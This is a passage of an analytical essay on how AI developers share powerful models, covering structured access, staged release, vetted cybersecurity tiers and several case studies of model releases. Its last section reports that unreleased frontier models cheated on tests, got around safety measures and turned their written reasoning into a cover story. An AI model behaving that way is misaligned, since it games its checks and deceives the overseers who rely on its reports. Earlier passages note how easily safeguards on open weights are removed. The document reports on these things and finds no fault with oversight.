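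The argument depends mainly on the claim about good and bad uses. Selective disclosure, which means controlling a technology only by choosing what information to publish, works well for plain facts. A government can announce how many nuclear warheads it has and keep their locations secret. Model weights are more like a blueprint, because they let people do something that can serve many purposes. Shevlane writes that there is "no sweet spot", because users know either too little to use the technology at all or enough to use it however they like.

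Shevlane's example is DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft researchers built in 2019. The researchers worried that its replies were often offensive or biased, so they published the model without the code that produces text. The model could not reply without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online could use the full chatbot, including its offensive replies. Shevlane allows that people determined enough to look for the code may be more responsible on average, but this is a very rough way to choose users.

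DialoGPT is slightly easy to criticize because its missing piece was so simple to replace. GPT-2's weights were much more expensive to replace, but once the Brown students published their version, it was equally available to students and spammers.

Being able to recall a model matters because developers are bad at predicting what people will do with it, as OpenAI found with GPT-2 and GPT-3. A model's effects can also change when the model itself doesn't, for example because somebody builds another tool that works well with it. *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, Shevlane's summary of the paper for the Centre for the Governance of AI, connects this to the "Collingridge dilemma", the theory that by the time a technology's effects are apparent, they are already irreversible. A developer that has kept the model can still withdraw it or narrow what it does.

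Shevlane concedes that a developer can't let people use a model without revealing some information about it. People who use GPT-3, for example, can see that it continues a passage rather than filling in missing words. They also learn that such a model is possible, which may be the most useful thing for a competitor to know.

### Why GPT-2 does not count

Shevlane classifies OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 as selective disclosure rather than structured access, for two reasons, even though the release limited what the public could do with the technology. First, OpenAI tried to limit misuse by publishing smaller models, but a smaller model is worse at nearly everything, so the policy restricted legitimate uses along with harmful ones. Second, OpenAI could not stop people from modifying the models, since anyone who downloaded one could fine-tune it.

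This seems right for the public releases, but the interface that returned only text to some of OpenAI's research partners in 2019 fits his definition, though it served only a few people.

Shevlane also distinguishes structured access, which deals with what people can do, from structured transparency, which deals with what they know. Trask and others had set out structured transparency in 2020. They wanted rules about who should be able to know what, when, and what they may do with the knowledge. The standard example is a sniffer dog, which signals that a bag contains explosives without revealing anything else about its contents.

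| Approach | What the developer controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Selective disclosure | Which information it publishes | GPT-2's four releases, DialoGPT |
| Structured transparency | Who learns which facts | An auditor learns the result of a test on a private model |
| Structured access | What people can do with the model | GPT-3's API |

The two structured approaches are compatible, and a lab probably needs both. Customers who cannot examine a model have to rely on the lab's description of it, and they have better reason to trust that description if an outside auditor can test the model.

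### Local copies and cloud services

Structured access does not require an API. A developer could try to build the controls into a model that runs on people's own computers, and Shevlane describes several techniques for this from research from 2018 to 2021. The developer could train a smaller, simpler model on the original's outputs and distribute that instead. The smaller model hides the original's structure and is less suitable for fine-tuning. The developer could also add weights that don't affect the model's performance unless someone alters them, in which case the model performs very badly, or train the model to work well only for people who have a secret key.

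He calls the local approach "an uphill struggle", and thinks the cloud is the natural home for structured access. The main differences are these:

| | Model on the user's computer | Model on the developer's servers |
|---|---|---|
| Rules about purpose | Hard to enforce | The developer can monitor use and block accounts |
| Changing the rules later | Limited, for example to licences that expire | Possible at any time |
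| Fine-tuning | The user can attempt it freely | The developer can allow some kinds and refuse others |
| Without an internet connection | Works | Does not work |
| Cost of running the service | Falls on the user | Falls on the developer |

The last two rows favour local copies. A self-driving car has to keep running its model when it loses its signal, and a university lab may not be able to afford to run a public service. Developers keep control by holding the model themselves, usually behind a cloud service, but they can also do this without one. In 2020 DeepMind gave biologists AlphaFold 2's predictions of COVID-19 protein structures without building an interface.

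More recent evidence supports Shevlane's doubts about local controls. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, tested two open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on hacking tasks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) reports that safeguards barely hindered the testing, and that people who have the weights can often easily reverse a model's training to refuse harmful requests.

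### A chatbot that only does mathematics

Shevlane illustrates layered control with a chatbot that answers only mathematics questions. A developer can build it on GPT-3 without retraining the model, by writing code that inserts the user's input into a fixed template and sends the result to the API.

The template begins with three questions and their answers. The first two ask for the name of the long side of a triangle (the hypotenuse) and the mathematical term for a whole number (an integer). The third asks who the Democratic candidate was in the 1996 American presidential election, and the answer is an apology explaining that the chatbot only answers questions about mathematics. The user's question comes next, followed by a blank for the answer. GPT-3 continues the text, and the code shows the continuation to the user as the chatbot's reply.

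The examples in the template are meant to set a pattern in which GPT-3 answers a question about geometry but apologizes when asked about politics. The template only makes an apology more likely, and does not remove any of GPT-3's knowledge of politics.

The template is a fairly weak barrier on its own. Its three examples may not cover a borderline question, such as how many votes a candidate needs to win, and a user could type something that sets up a different pattern. A person with a copy of GPT-3 could just delete the template. But users only reach the model through OpenAI's servers, where OpenAI can see the prompts. If the chatbot's developer quietly loosened the template to let people generate anything, OpenAI could notice and cut the developer off. The example shows why Shevlane wants controls at several levels, because the template steers the model, the developer's code keeps users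 away from the template, and OpenAI watches the developer.

### The centralization objection

Structured access leaves the developer deciding who may do what with the technology. Shevlane himself raises this as an objection, and notes that people may particularly distrust a developer that makes money from selling access. OpenAI's handling of the GPT-3 API gives the objection some support, since the company exempted the maker of AI Dungeon from its filters while promoting the game.

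One argument for structured access borrows a distinction from the early twentieth-century American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld. A person has a freedom if they may do something themselves, and a power if they can change what other people may do. When a lab publishes a model, every user gets the freedom to use it as they like, but nobody gets any power over how others use it. Someone who worries about fake comments on public consultations can now write them too, but can't stop others from doing so. On this view, the lab gives up its power over the model's use without passing that power to the public.

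Shevlane separates two meanings of democratization: that many people can use a technology, and that people can collectively influence how developers design and deploy it. People who call open models "democratic" tend to blur these meanings, which can conflict because a community cannot enforce a common rule on thousands of private copies.

Labs still mostly use "democratize" to mean wide use. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*, "democratized access" is one of OpenAI's principles for giving security workers its hacking models. By this OpenAI means using objective criteria and identity checks to let in legitimate users of all sizes. This may well be a fair way to run the program, but the users do not vote on the criteria.

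Shevlane also doubts that less powerful people would gain most from free access. He points out that handcuffs are easy to buy, but this has not given more people the power to make arrests. Similarly, an employee can't simply start using an AI surveillance system on the boss. Structured access could even restrain the powerful, if developers refused to serve governments that want AI for political repression.

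The Hohfeld argument correctly shows that publishing a model does not give the public control, but it does not show that an API does. Under the GPT-3 API, OpenAI had the freedom to use the model as it liked and power over the rules, and customers had neither. Shevlane accepts this, and says the only way to really distribute the power is to make structured access part of a wider system of governance. Governments could forbid developers from serving certain users, as they forbid shops from selling alcohol to children, or set standards for who gets which capabilities. His reply therefore defends a regulated version of structured access that did not exist when he wrote.

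Freedom also has value in itself. AISI, which takes risk seriously, lists real benefits of open-weight models: people can run them privately, adapt them, and depend on them without worrying that the provider will change or withdraw them. The handcuffs comparison is also a little convenient, because handcuffs are of little use without the legal authority to arrest people, but no one needs authority to use a language model for homework or a small business.

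### Research on models that nobody can download

Researchers who want to know why a model behaves as it does need to look inside it, which an interface that only returns text does not allow. Shevlane thought cloud services could recover much of what researchers lose. A researcher could send the developer a program that analyses the model, and the developer could run it and return the results. He suggested that labs could also give researchers special logins with deeper access than customers get, and let them study versions of a model from earlier in its training. He left open how much of a model's workings a lab can show without helping someone steal the model.

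Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, asked what access to models researchers need. They sorted access into five kinds: sampling text from a model, fine-tuning it, inspecting its internals, modifying its internals, and getting extra information, such as what the training data contained. They then recorded how the researchers behind 66 AI safety papers had accessed the models they studied.

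| Research area | Own organisation's model | API | Open model | A mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment (making models do what people want) | 11 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Evaluation (testing abilities and safety) | 5 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Interpretability (explaining what happens inside) | 14 | 0 | 9 | 2 |
| Robustness (behaviour under attack or in new conditions) | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Only six of the 66 papers in Bucknall and Trager's sample relied on an API alone, and five of those six were evaluations. The sample exaggerates how often researchers study their own organisation's models, because it started with the publications of five AI organisations and then added papers that cited them. But this bias does not easily explain why no alignment or interpretability papers relied on an API alone. Among the 18 papers by academics, ten used open models and five used an API.

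The two also interviewed 12 researchers. Seven of them, all at universities, said that access largely determined which projects they took on. Some could not be sure what they were studying. One published paper attributed a model's behaviour to a particular training method, but its author later heard from several credible sources that the developer had not used that method on the model. However, the interviewees thought that sampling text alone was enough for many tests of what a model can do, provided someone paid for all the text.

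Bucknall and Trager recommended that labs build "research APIs" for trusted researchers. These would offer fine-tuning, show token probabilities, keep old versions available, and provide families of related models. Labs would also disclose more about how they trained each model. Staged release had provided a model family almost by accident when OpenAI published GPT-2 in four sizes in 2019, and researchers lost that benefit when labs moved to APIs.

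A lab can provide most of this access without releasing its weights. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023) points out, for example, that a lab can offer its base model, the version before the final training that shapes its behaviour, through an API. The lab largely decides whether outsiders get such access.

Three years later, a few professional evaluators get the deepest access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outsiders often get only an API and that access still depends on the developer's discretion. It names the British and American government testing institutes and two non-profits, METR and Apollo Research, as having had more access in tests or pilots. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes a scale of access levels covering the model, information about it, and the time allowed for testing, because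 companies are inconsistent in reporting what they provide.

Ordinary academics mostly get help paying for access. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined ten programs that offer researchers AI models or computing, six of them run by AI labs. Eight of the ten gave out credits or user accounts. Six did not state how long the access would last, and seven did not report whether anyone used it. Credits alone do not let a researcher see inside a model.

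Universities can be an obstacle too. Lavinda won a workspace for 25 people from a provider and then asked her own university for permission to use it, as its policy required even for free tools. She got an automated ticket and, 18 days later, still had no decision. This is one case, which she documented herself, and 18 days is not long by university standards. But the case suggests that counting awards overstates how much research the programs make possible.

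### Training a rival on the outputs

An API hides a model's weights, but customers still receive its text, which a developer can use to train another model. Shevlane recognized this risk and suggested quotas on how often each user can query a model. But a large, honest business may need as much text as someone building a substitute, so a quota strict enough to stop copying would drive away some of the best customers. OpenAI's terms also forbid such copying, and it can enforce them against its own customers if it catches them.

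Users can train their own model on the answers they receive, which weakens the claim that a developer can offer the tool and keep the information. Each answer gives away a little of both. The claim still partly holds, because the new model may not match the original and the developer can cut off a user it suspects. Publishing the weights, by contrast, would give away the whole model at once.

### When the equivalent is a download away

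A lab can stop people from copying its model, but not from training an equally good one. If such a model is available for download, a would-be attacker can use it instead of trying to get past the first lab's controls. The value of structured access therefore depends heavily on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, estimated that open-weight models were about three months behind closed ones in December 2026. The best open-weight model on an index that combines many tests was the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, and a publicly available closed model had first reached its score 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

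Other measurements vary a good deal. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has its own index of general ability, and its *Open-weight models* covers hacking skill. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses the length of tasks that models can complete. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, separates public tests from private ones, whose questions outsiders can't see.

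| Source | What it measures | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks completed | About 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best open model | About 3 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 17 public and private tests | 4 to 6 months on public tests, 8 to 10 on private ones |

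The difference between public and private tests suggests that the shorter estimates make open models look slightly better than they are, since developers can prepare for a test they have seen. Raschka also notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. A gap of three to seven months still seems a reasonable summary for late 2026, close to the four to seven months that Shevlane estimated for the delay of GPT-2.

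Some people conclude that restricting access is pointless. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) argues that attackers can increasingly use freely available models that have closed the gap with Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusually strong hacking abilities.

"Moot" seems too strong. AISI treats the gap as preparation time, when defenders with the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. It also warned that its results did not predict whether open models would match the most recent jumps, including Mythos. But a few months helps only if people fix weaknesses quickly, and they often do not. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the fixes.

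Structured access now serves roughly the same purpose as staged release did, which is to gain time. Its advantage is that a lab can choose who uses the best model in the meantime.

### Vetted users

Shevlane suggested that a developer could offer "tiered access for different types of actors". Labs have taken this furthest in cybersecurity, where the good and bad uses are almost identical, because a person who finds a security flaw in a program can fix it or use it to break in. Filtering requests by content alone can't separate the two uses, so the labs also consider who is asking.

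OpenAI had three levels by May 2026, according to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026):

| Level | Intended users | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Everyone | Standard safeguards |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber | Verified security workers | Fewer refusals for work such as analysing malware and testing repairs |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | A small group, starting with defenders of critical infrastructure | The fewest refusals, with stronger identity checks and account controls |

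OpenAI did not expect GPT-5.5-Cyber to be much better at hacking than GPT-5.5. It had mainly trained the model to be more permissive, so the access levels differed in what users were allowed to do with similar capabilities. Even verified users of GPT-5.5 could not get help with stealing passwords or attacking other people's systems. The arrangement is a very clear example of Shevlane's procedural controls.

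The levels now offer more to the people admitted to them. In August OpenAI reorganised the scheme under the name Daybreak. OpenAI wrote that the Blue tier gave approved defenders a general model with looser safeguards, and the Red tier gave them models trained specifically for security work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that the leading models had often refused many defenders' requests, and that the new Red model had responded to 95% of advanced security requests in testing. OpenAI also let companies such as IBM and Cisco build the models into products for their own customers, which lets more people benefit but puts another company between OpenAI and the user.

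OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* followed on 5 November 2026. According to *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026), OpenAI first gave it to a small number of approved customers because of concern that it could make attacks much more powerful if misused.

Anthropic runs a similar scheme. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that the company's generally available models block most cybersecurity work, but vetted professionals can apply for one of three tiers with fewer blocks. According to Anthropic's help pages, organisations can apply for any tier, while individuals, such as independent researchers and volunteers who maintain free software, can apply for the lowest. With *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders* (2026), Anthropic extended access to American government security teams on 30 November.

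Approval also covers new models as they come out, much as Solaiman and colleagues had suggested for research partners in 2019.

Vetted users accept closer surveillance in exchange for access without the filters, according to LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA : Anthropic étend son Cyber Verification Program* (2026). This loss of privacy may be awkward for a security company, since its queries could reveal weaknesses in its clients' systems.

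Vetting also has limits. A lab can check who a person is much more easily than what they will do with the model's output. Honest people can lose control of their accounts, which is presumably why OpenAI required stronger protection against phishing for its most permissive models from June 2026. Vetting probably hurts beginners most, who have legitimate reasons to learn about security but no employer or track record to show. Even so, these schemes seem clearly better than giving everyone the same model, which would force a lab to choose between helping attackers and refusing defenders.

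### A shared host and government standards

Shevlane ended his paper with two proposals for taking some of these decisions away from the labs. The first, which he called "GitHub for structured access", was an independent body that would host models from many developers, employ experts to decide who could use which capabilities, and check that users kept to the rules. This would particularly help universities and small companies that can't run a secure service of their own. The second was for governments to set standards for access, perhaps including a minimum that developers must give to outside researchers.

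Nobody seems to have built the shared host. Two years later, Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) still recommended an independently run access program for researchers. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) suggested that the National AI Research Resource, a US public program, could set a standard procedure. By September 2026, Lavinda's list included the program's pilot, but as a source of computing.

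The closest effort may be a taskforce of labs, evaluators and security experts that the British defence think tank RUSI set up to study the risks of giving outsiders access to closed models. RUSI (2026) limited the work to evaluation companies and independent researchers, leaving out regulators. The taskforce produced a framework for labs to follow but did not host any models.

A lab probably has little reason to give its model weights, its most valuable file, to another organization, and a host that held every lab's weights would be an obvious target for theft. The universities that would gain most from a shared host can already upload their models to ordinary sites for free.

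Governments have done more, though most of it is still vague or voluntary. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with its AI law, asks for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not define the word. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* tries to fill that gap with a set of access levels. According to Mozilla, the US government debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A ban would have gone well beyond Shevlane's proposal by making something like structured access compulsory.

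Experience with social media companies suggests that a legal right of access can give researchers less access than intended. The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to open data to vetted researchers, but *The Accountability Paradox* (2025) found that the platforms fell short of this. X had closed its academic program in 2023 and sent researchers to its paid service, and TikTok asked applicants for more documentation than academic journals usually do. Without such a statute, an AI lab that has to provide "appropriate" access could meet that requirement with something quite close to an ordinary customer account.

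## Other releases as test cases

Terms such as staged release and structured access grew out of OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 and GPT-3, so they naturally fit those two models. The choices other developers made about how to share powerful models between 2020 and 2022 are a harder test of these terms.

### Solaiman's scale

Irene Solaiman, the lead author of OpenAI's 2019 report on GPT-2, later moved to Hugging Face. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), she sorted the release methods developers had used for generative AI systems into six levels.

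| Level | What outsiders get | Main gain | Main loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or only an announcement | The developer keeps complete control | Nobody else can study the system |
| Gradual or staged | More of the system over time | Time to study risks and watch for misuse | Someone may leak it between stages |
| Hosted | A website or similar service that returns output | People without technical skill can try it | Research stops at typing things in and reading what comes out |
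| API | A connection for their own programs, sometimes with fine-tuning | More research, which the developer can track and limit | No access to the rest of the system, such as the training data |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not every component | Much more thorough research | Users can remove filters, and misuse is hard to track |
| Fully open | Weights, code, data and documentation | Anyone can examine or rebuild the system | Controls are hardest to enforce |

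Solaiman sees a tension between reducing misuse and sharing power. A closed system is easier to control, but it leaves the decisions to a few rich companies, which rarely employ the people their systems affect most. Hugging Face, which funded her work, runs a site for sharing models and so has an interest in openness, though she also treats misuse as a serious problem.

The six levels do not really form a single scale, because "staged" describes how access changes over time, while the others describe how much access people have at one moment. Each GPT-2 model, for example, was downloadable as soon as OpenAI released it. Solaiman deals with this by classifying systems by their original release, so GPT-2 counts as staged even though anyone can now download all of it. She treats the choice between approved users and the general public as a separate question, which can arise at the hosted, API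 or downloadable level.

She found that developers had limited access to language models more often since GPT-2. Most models with fewer than six billion parameters were relatively open, while most larger models from big companies were closed. This does not show that GPT-2 started the trend, because models were also becoming more expensive and more valuable. She could count only systems that developers had disclosed, so she probably missed some of the most closed ones.

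Six releases show where the levels work and where they do not:

| System | Dates | Closest level | What the level misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Some predictions in 2020, code and database in July 2021 | Staged, then downloadable | People first got answers without any use of the model |
| Gopher | December 2021 | Fully closed | DeepMind explained how it built the model |
| DALL-E 2 | April to September 2022 | Hosted | The number of users grew enormously |
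| OPT-175B | May 2022 | Downloadable | Meta chose who could download it |
| BLOOM | July 2022 | Fully open | The license forbids some uses |
| Stable Diffusion | August 2022 | Staged | Some researchers had the weights from the first stage |

### Papers and predictions without the model

DeepMind, the London lab owned by Google's parent company, finished training Gopher in December 2020 and announced it a year later. Gopher had 280 billion parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion and outperformed it on many tests. DeepMind (2021) published three papers on Gopher and related work but did not give outsiders the weights or an API. The lab said it had no plans to commercialize the model, according to *DeepMind debuts massive language A.I. that approaches human-level reading comprehension* (Kahn, 2021).

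In their discussion of safety in *Scaling Language Models*, Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021) did not explain the release decision, but they thought many of a model's harms were easier to fix after the main training than during it, through fine-tuning, monitoring or "controlled or staged release strategies". Training is so expensive that developers rarely repeat it, so a mistake made there lasts a long time. The right behavior also depends on the use. A chatbot should avoid toxic language, but a translation program may need to reproduce it to be accurate.

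This is a reasonable argument for keeping control of a model but a weak one for keeping it out of use. DeepMind could learn how to fix harms in a real application only if someone built one with the model. The reasoning seems to support offering access through an API more than withholding the model, as DeepMind did with Gopher.

Solaiman classes Gopher as fully closed, which is right about the model but a little misleading about the research, because Rae and colleagues described how they filtered the training text, including the thresholds for discarding repetitive pages. This is selective disclosure in Shevlane's sense, but it is nearly the reverse of what he recommended, because a skilled rival got useful information while a student or small business got nothing to use.

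By contrast, DeepMind openly released AlphaFold, its system for predicting the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. It gave biologists some of the predictions in 2020, then in July 2021 published the code and opened a free database of predictions with the European Bioinformatics Institute. *How our principles helped define AlphaFold's release* (Kavukcuoglu, Kohli and colleagues, 2022) describes this as an attempt to benefit society while examining the ethical risks. DeepMind had considered leaving out low-confidence predictions, but the outside experts it consulted persuaded it to include them with their confidence levels, so that biologists could judge when to use another method.

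This is DeepMind's own account, but it describes a specific change that outsiders made to a release. It is hard to find a comparably specific change that OpenAI's partners made in 2019.

Publishing predictions without the model does not fit any of Solaiman's levels. It is not hosted access, because biologists could not query AlphaFold. It offers quite good protection, since people get only the predictions that the developer chose to make. But this approach works because biologists want the shapes of a known list of proteins. OpenAI could not have generated in advance all the text that GPT-3's users would want, although the samples it published from GPT-2 served researchers who only needed examples.

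DeepMind was less open with AlphaFold 3 in May 2024, when it published a paper without the code. The editor-in-chief of *Nature* appeared to suggest that biosecurity was a reason, but Undark found that DeepMind had never explicitly said so. DeepMind released the code for academic use six months later. Google DeepMind wrote in *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3* (2024) that it had drawn on expert advice and early evidence of how people used AlphaFold 2, which applies the logic of staged release to successive versions of a system.

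### DALL-E 2 and the number of users

OpenAI introduced its image generator DALL-E 2 in April 2022. The company first gave access to a few testers, then admitted people from a waitlist, and opened sign-up to everyone in September. As with GPT-3, it said it wanted to learn from real use before letting more people in.

On Solaiman's scale, DALL-E 2 stayed at the hosted level until OpenAI added an API seven months after launch. Its growth from 200 to 1.5 million users, which probably mattered more for risk, happened entirely within that level. "Iterative deployment" fits better because it refers to widening use. The release was also gradual in the ordinary sense, so it could reasonably go under two of the scale's six levels.

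A developer that hosts a model can withdraw access to it quickly. Solaiman gives the example of Galactica, a language model that Meta released with a public demonstration in 2022. Meta took the demonstration down within three days, after people pointed out risks such as disinformation.

An API gives outsiders more to work with, sometimes more than the developer intended. Researchers worked out the undisclosed sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 models by testing them through the API. The result was useful to science, but it also showed that an API can reveal more than text.

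### Weights on request

In May 2022, Meta released OPT-175B, an attempt to replicate GPT-3 with the same number of parameters. Meta's researchers argued that restricted access to large language models had hindered work on problems such as bias and toxicity. They published the training code and offered the weights to researchers in universities, government and industry labs who applied and were approved.

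Meta's approach resembles the partner sharing that OpenAI tried with GPT-2, but with far less supervision. Instead of negotiating with each partner, Meta used one application process and a non-commercial license, which could serve hundreds or thousands of people. This largely solved the problem of scale that OpenAI had complained about, but made a leak much more likely.

Solaiman would call this downloadable access with a gate, and she considers the gate unreliable because researchers share things with one another. It isn't structured access, because Meta could not see what researchers did with the model or stop them from fine-tuning it, though controlling who could apply is a kind of use control. Many researchers wanted the weights for fine-tuning. Zellers had released the largest Grover model in much the same way in 2019. Meta shared its next language model, LLaMA, by request in February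 2023, and someone posted the weights online within about a week.

Stable Diffusion had already shown the weakness. The start-up Stability AI built this image generator with several research groups and wanted it to reach billions of people. Solaiman treats it as a staged release in which people first used a hosted version, and reports that the weights leaked 12 days later. However, Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* says the first stage also gave approved researchers the weights. Meanwhile, more than 10,000 testers were making 1.7 million images a day.

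A tester who receives only images has no weights to leak. The weights most likely leaked through someone who had them legitimately, or through the arrangements for sharing them. If so, the leak was a failure of sharing weights on request and is little evidence against hosting.

The dates do not quite fit Solaiman's figure. Stability AI announced the researchers' stage on 10 August 2022. AI Incident Database's *Stable Diffusion Abused by 4chan Users to Deepfake Celebrity Porn* dates the incident to 17 August, when users of the forum 4chan were reportedly making fake pornographic images of celebrities with the leaked model. The public release followed on 22 August, twelve days after the researchers' stage, so Solaiman may have counted to the wrong event or started from an earlier test.

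The leak brought the public release forward by only a few days. It revealed a kind of misuse before the release, as a stage is supposed to, but Stability AI published the weights anyway. The standard package included a filter for offensive images, but ActuIA noted that users could disable it. Solaiman adds that the filter mainly blocked sexual content and let violence through. She also thinks proper research on a system's social effects usually takes at least several weeks, and sometimes years. The 12-day stage was therefore more like a launch rehearsal than the process OpenAI had attempted with GPT-2.

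Willison (2022) wrote in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* that the main difference from DALL-E was that "they released the whole thing". Stable Diffusion also needed less than 10 gigabytes of memory, so it could run on a good home computer, whereas GPT-3's weights would have been useless to most individuals. OpenAI dropped the DALL-E 2 waitlist five weeks after Stable Diffusion's release. It credited better safeguards, and competition may have contributed, but by then the waitlist could no longer stop a determined person from using Stable Diffusion to make the images OpenAI prohibited.

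### Open weights with a license

In July 2022, BigScience, a collaboration of over 1,000 researchers, released BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters that anyone could download. Hugging Face helped start and run the project, and French public agencies supplied about €3 million worth of computing. The group wanted universities, non-profits and small companies to be able to study and use a large model, since a few industrial labs controlled nearly all the others.

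Solaiman puts BLOOM at the fully open end of the scale, although BigScience released it under a Responsible AI License, which forbids certain uses. Stable Diffusion came with a similar license. A system can therefore be rated fully open and still restrict how people use it. BigScience had also not published the complete training dataset by late 2022, so BLOOM probably should not have been rated fully open.

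In Shevlane's terms, the license is a use control without modification controls or monitoring to support it. Solaiman points out that the model's owner has to pursue violations, which is expensive, and cannot see most uses. The license is still an improvement on Salesforce's request that people not misuse CTRL, which had no legal force. A company with lawyers and a reputation to protect will probably obey it, but the license was least able to restrain the 4chan users, who had no such worries.

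### Did withholding slow anyone?

The best evidence comes from case studies that Ben Cottier posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in late 2022, after a fellowship at the research organization Rethink Priorities. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* summarizes them. Cottier studied nine models, spent about 500 hours on the project and consulted around 30 experts. He counted a model as "GPT-3-like" if it predicted the next token, had a conventional design and took at least 10²³ arithmetic operations to train, about a third as many as GPT-3.

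| Date | What happened | Months after the GPT-3 paper |
|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | DeepMind finished training Gopher, which was better than GPT-3 | 7 |
| February 2022 | EleutherAI published GPT-NeoX-20B, which was clearly weaker | 20 |
| May 2022 | Meta offered OPT-175B to approved researchers | 23 |
| July 2022 | BigScience published BLOOM for anyone to download | 25 |
| August 2022 | Tsinghua University announced GLM-130B, with weights on application | 26 |

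The public waited more than two years for a GPT-3-like model that anyone could download, whereas Shevlane estimated that withholding GPT-2 caused a delay of four to seven months. The difference is mostly due to cost. Cottier estimated that the computing for GPT-3's final training run cost about $12 million, with a plausible range of $5 million to $33 million. Copying GPT-2 took about $50,000 worth of computing.

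EleutherAI, an independent research collective, is a useful test case because it wanted to replicate GPT-3 and publish the result. Connor Leahy, one of its founders, had decided in 2019 not to publish his copy of GPT-2. The collective depended on free computing from a cloud company, and its best model by early 2022 had used only about a sixth as much computing as GPT-3. A couple of students with donated computing could defeat OpenAI's policy in 2019, but by 2022 a team of capable volunteers could not.

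Cottier concluded that the delay in public access to a model like GPT-3 required both high training costs and OpenAI's decision to withhold the weights. If OpenAI had published them, nobody would have needed to train another copy, and GPT-2 had shown that withholding alone was not enough. Stable Diffusion supports this conclusion. Epoch AI estimates that training it took about a sixth of the computing used for GPT-3, on more efficient hardware, and the public had it less than five months after OpenAI announced DALL-E 2.

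Withholding did much less to slow the strongest competitors. Cottier thinks that Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and computing, and lacked only the knowledge that making language models much larger would pay off, which they got from OpenAI's papers. He guesses that without those papers, it would have taken about six months for anyone else to discover this, though it could have taken from one to 18. He also estimates that OpenAI held back the GPT-3 paper for four months and DeepMind held back the Gopher paper for nine, partly to delay wide access to such models.

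Cottier ranked publicity about GPT-3 as the factor that most sped up efforts to imitate it, ahead of donated computing and free software tools. Much of the excitement came from people showing what they had made with the API. This complicates the case for structured access, since an API that protects a model's weights also draws attention to what the model can do.

Cottier estimates that public training code for GPT-3 would have saved EleutherAI about two months and Meta about two weeks. Every developer he studied published its model's hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training, such as how much to adjust the weights at each step. He thinks this saved a replicator about 8% of the computing. A lab that withheld its weights but published everything else therefore made its rivals' work somewhat easier, but the weights were the part most people could not replace.

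He also estimated that generating 150 million words in a day would cost about $240 in computing with BLOOM, compared with $4,000 through OpenAI's API. By his estimate, a propagandist could produce text equal to 1% of all tweets for a year for around $160,000 in computing and $250,000 in wages. These figures are very rough and are not evidence that anyone has run such a campaign, but they suggest that publishing weights puts large-scale propaganda within the budget of groups that could never have trained the model.

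Cottier warned that many of the numbers in his case studies could be wrong by a large factor, that he was generalizing from a few models in one field, and that many of his conclusions rested on argument and intuition. His colleagues reviewed the work but did not check all of it. More importantly, he measured how models spread, so his results do not show whether the delay prevented any harm.

OPT-175B is also a doubtful replication. It barely met Cottier's standard, which allowed accuracy about 2% below GPT-3's on average across 14 tests, and he later wrote that he would probably not have counted it if he were starting the project again. Excluding it would strengthen the case that withholding worked, because the wait for a real equivalent would be longer. In November 2022 he was 90% confident that there was still no model clearly better than GPT-3 that anyone could download immediately.

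### Releasing nothing

Cottier was 70% confident that the leading developers would publish less in future. Four years later, on 24 November 2026, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. According to more than two dozen sources, many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use, and whether to train new ones at all.

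The sources said the models had been difficult, and perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Developers train these models partly by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models find more ways to cheat, including by getting around safety measures. Researchers used to rely on reading a model's written reasoning, but in the most advanced models they had seen that reasoning disappear or turn into a cover story.

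Mills's sources were anonymous, and worried employees are probably more likely to talk to a reporter. But neither company dismissed the concern in the replies Mills reported. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, but objected that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

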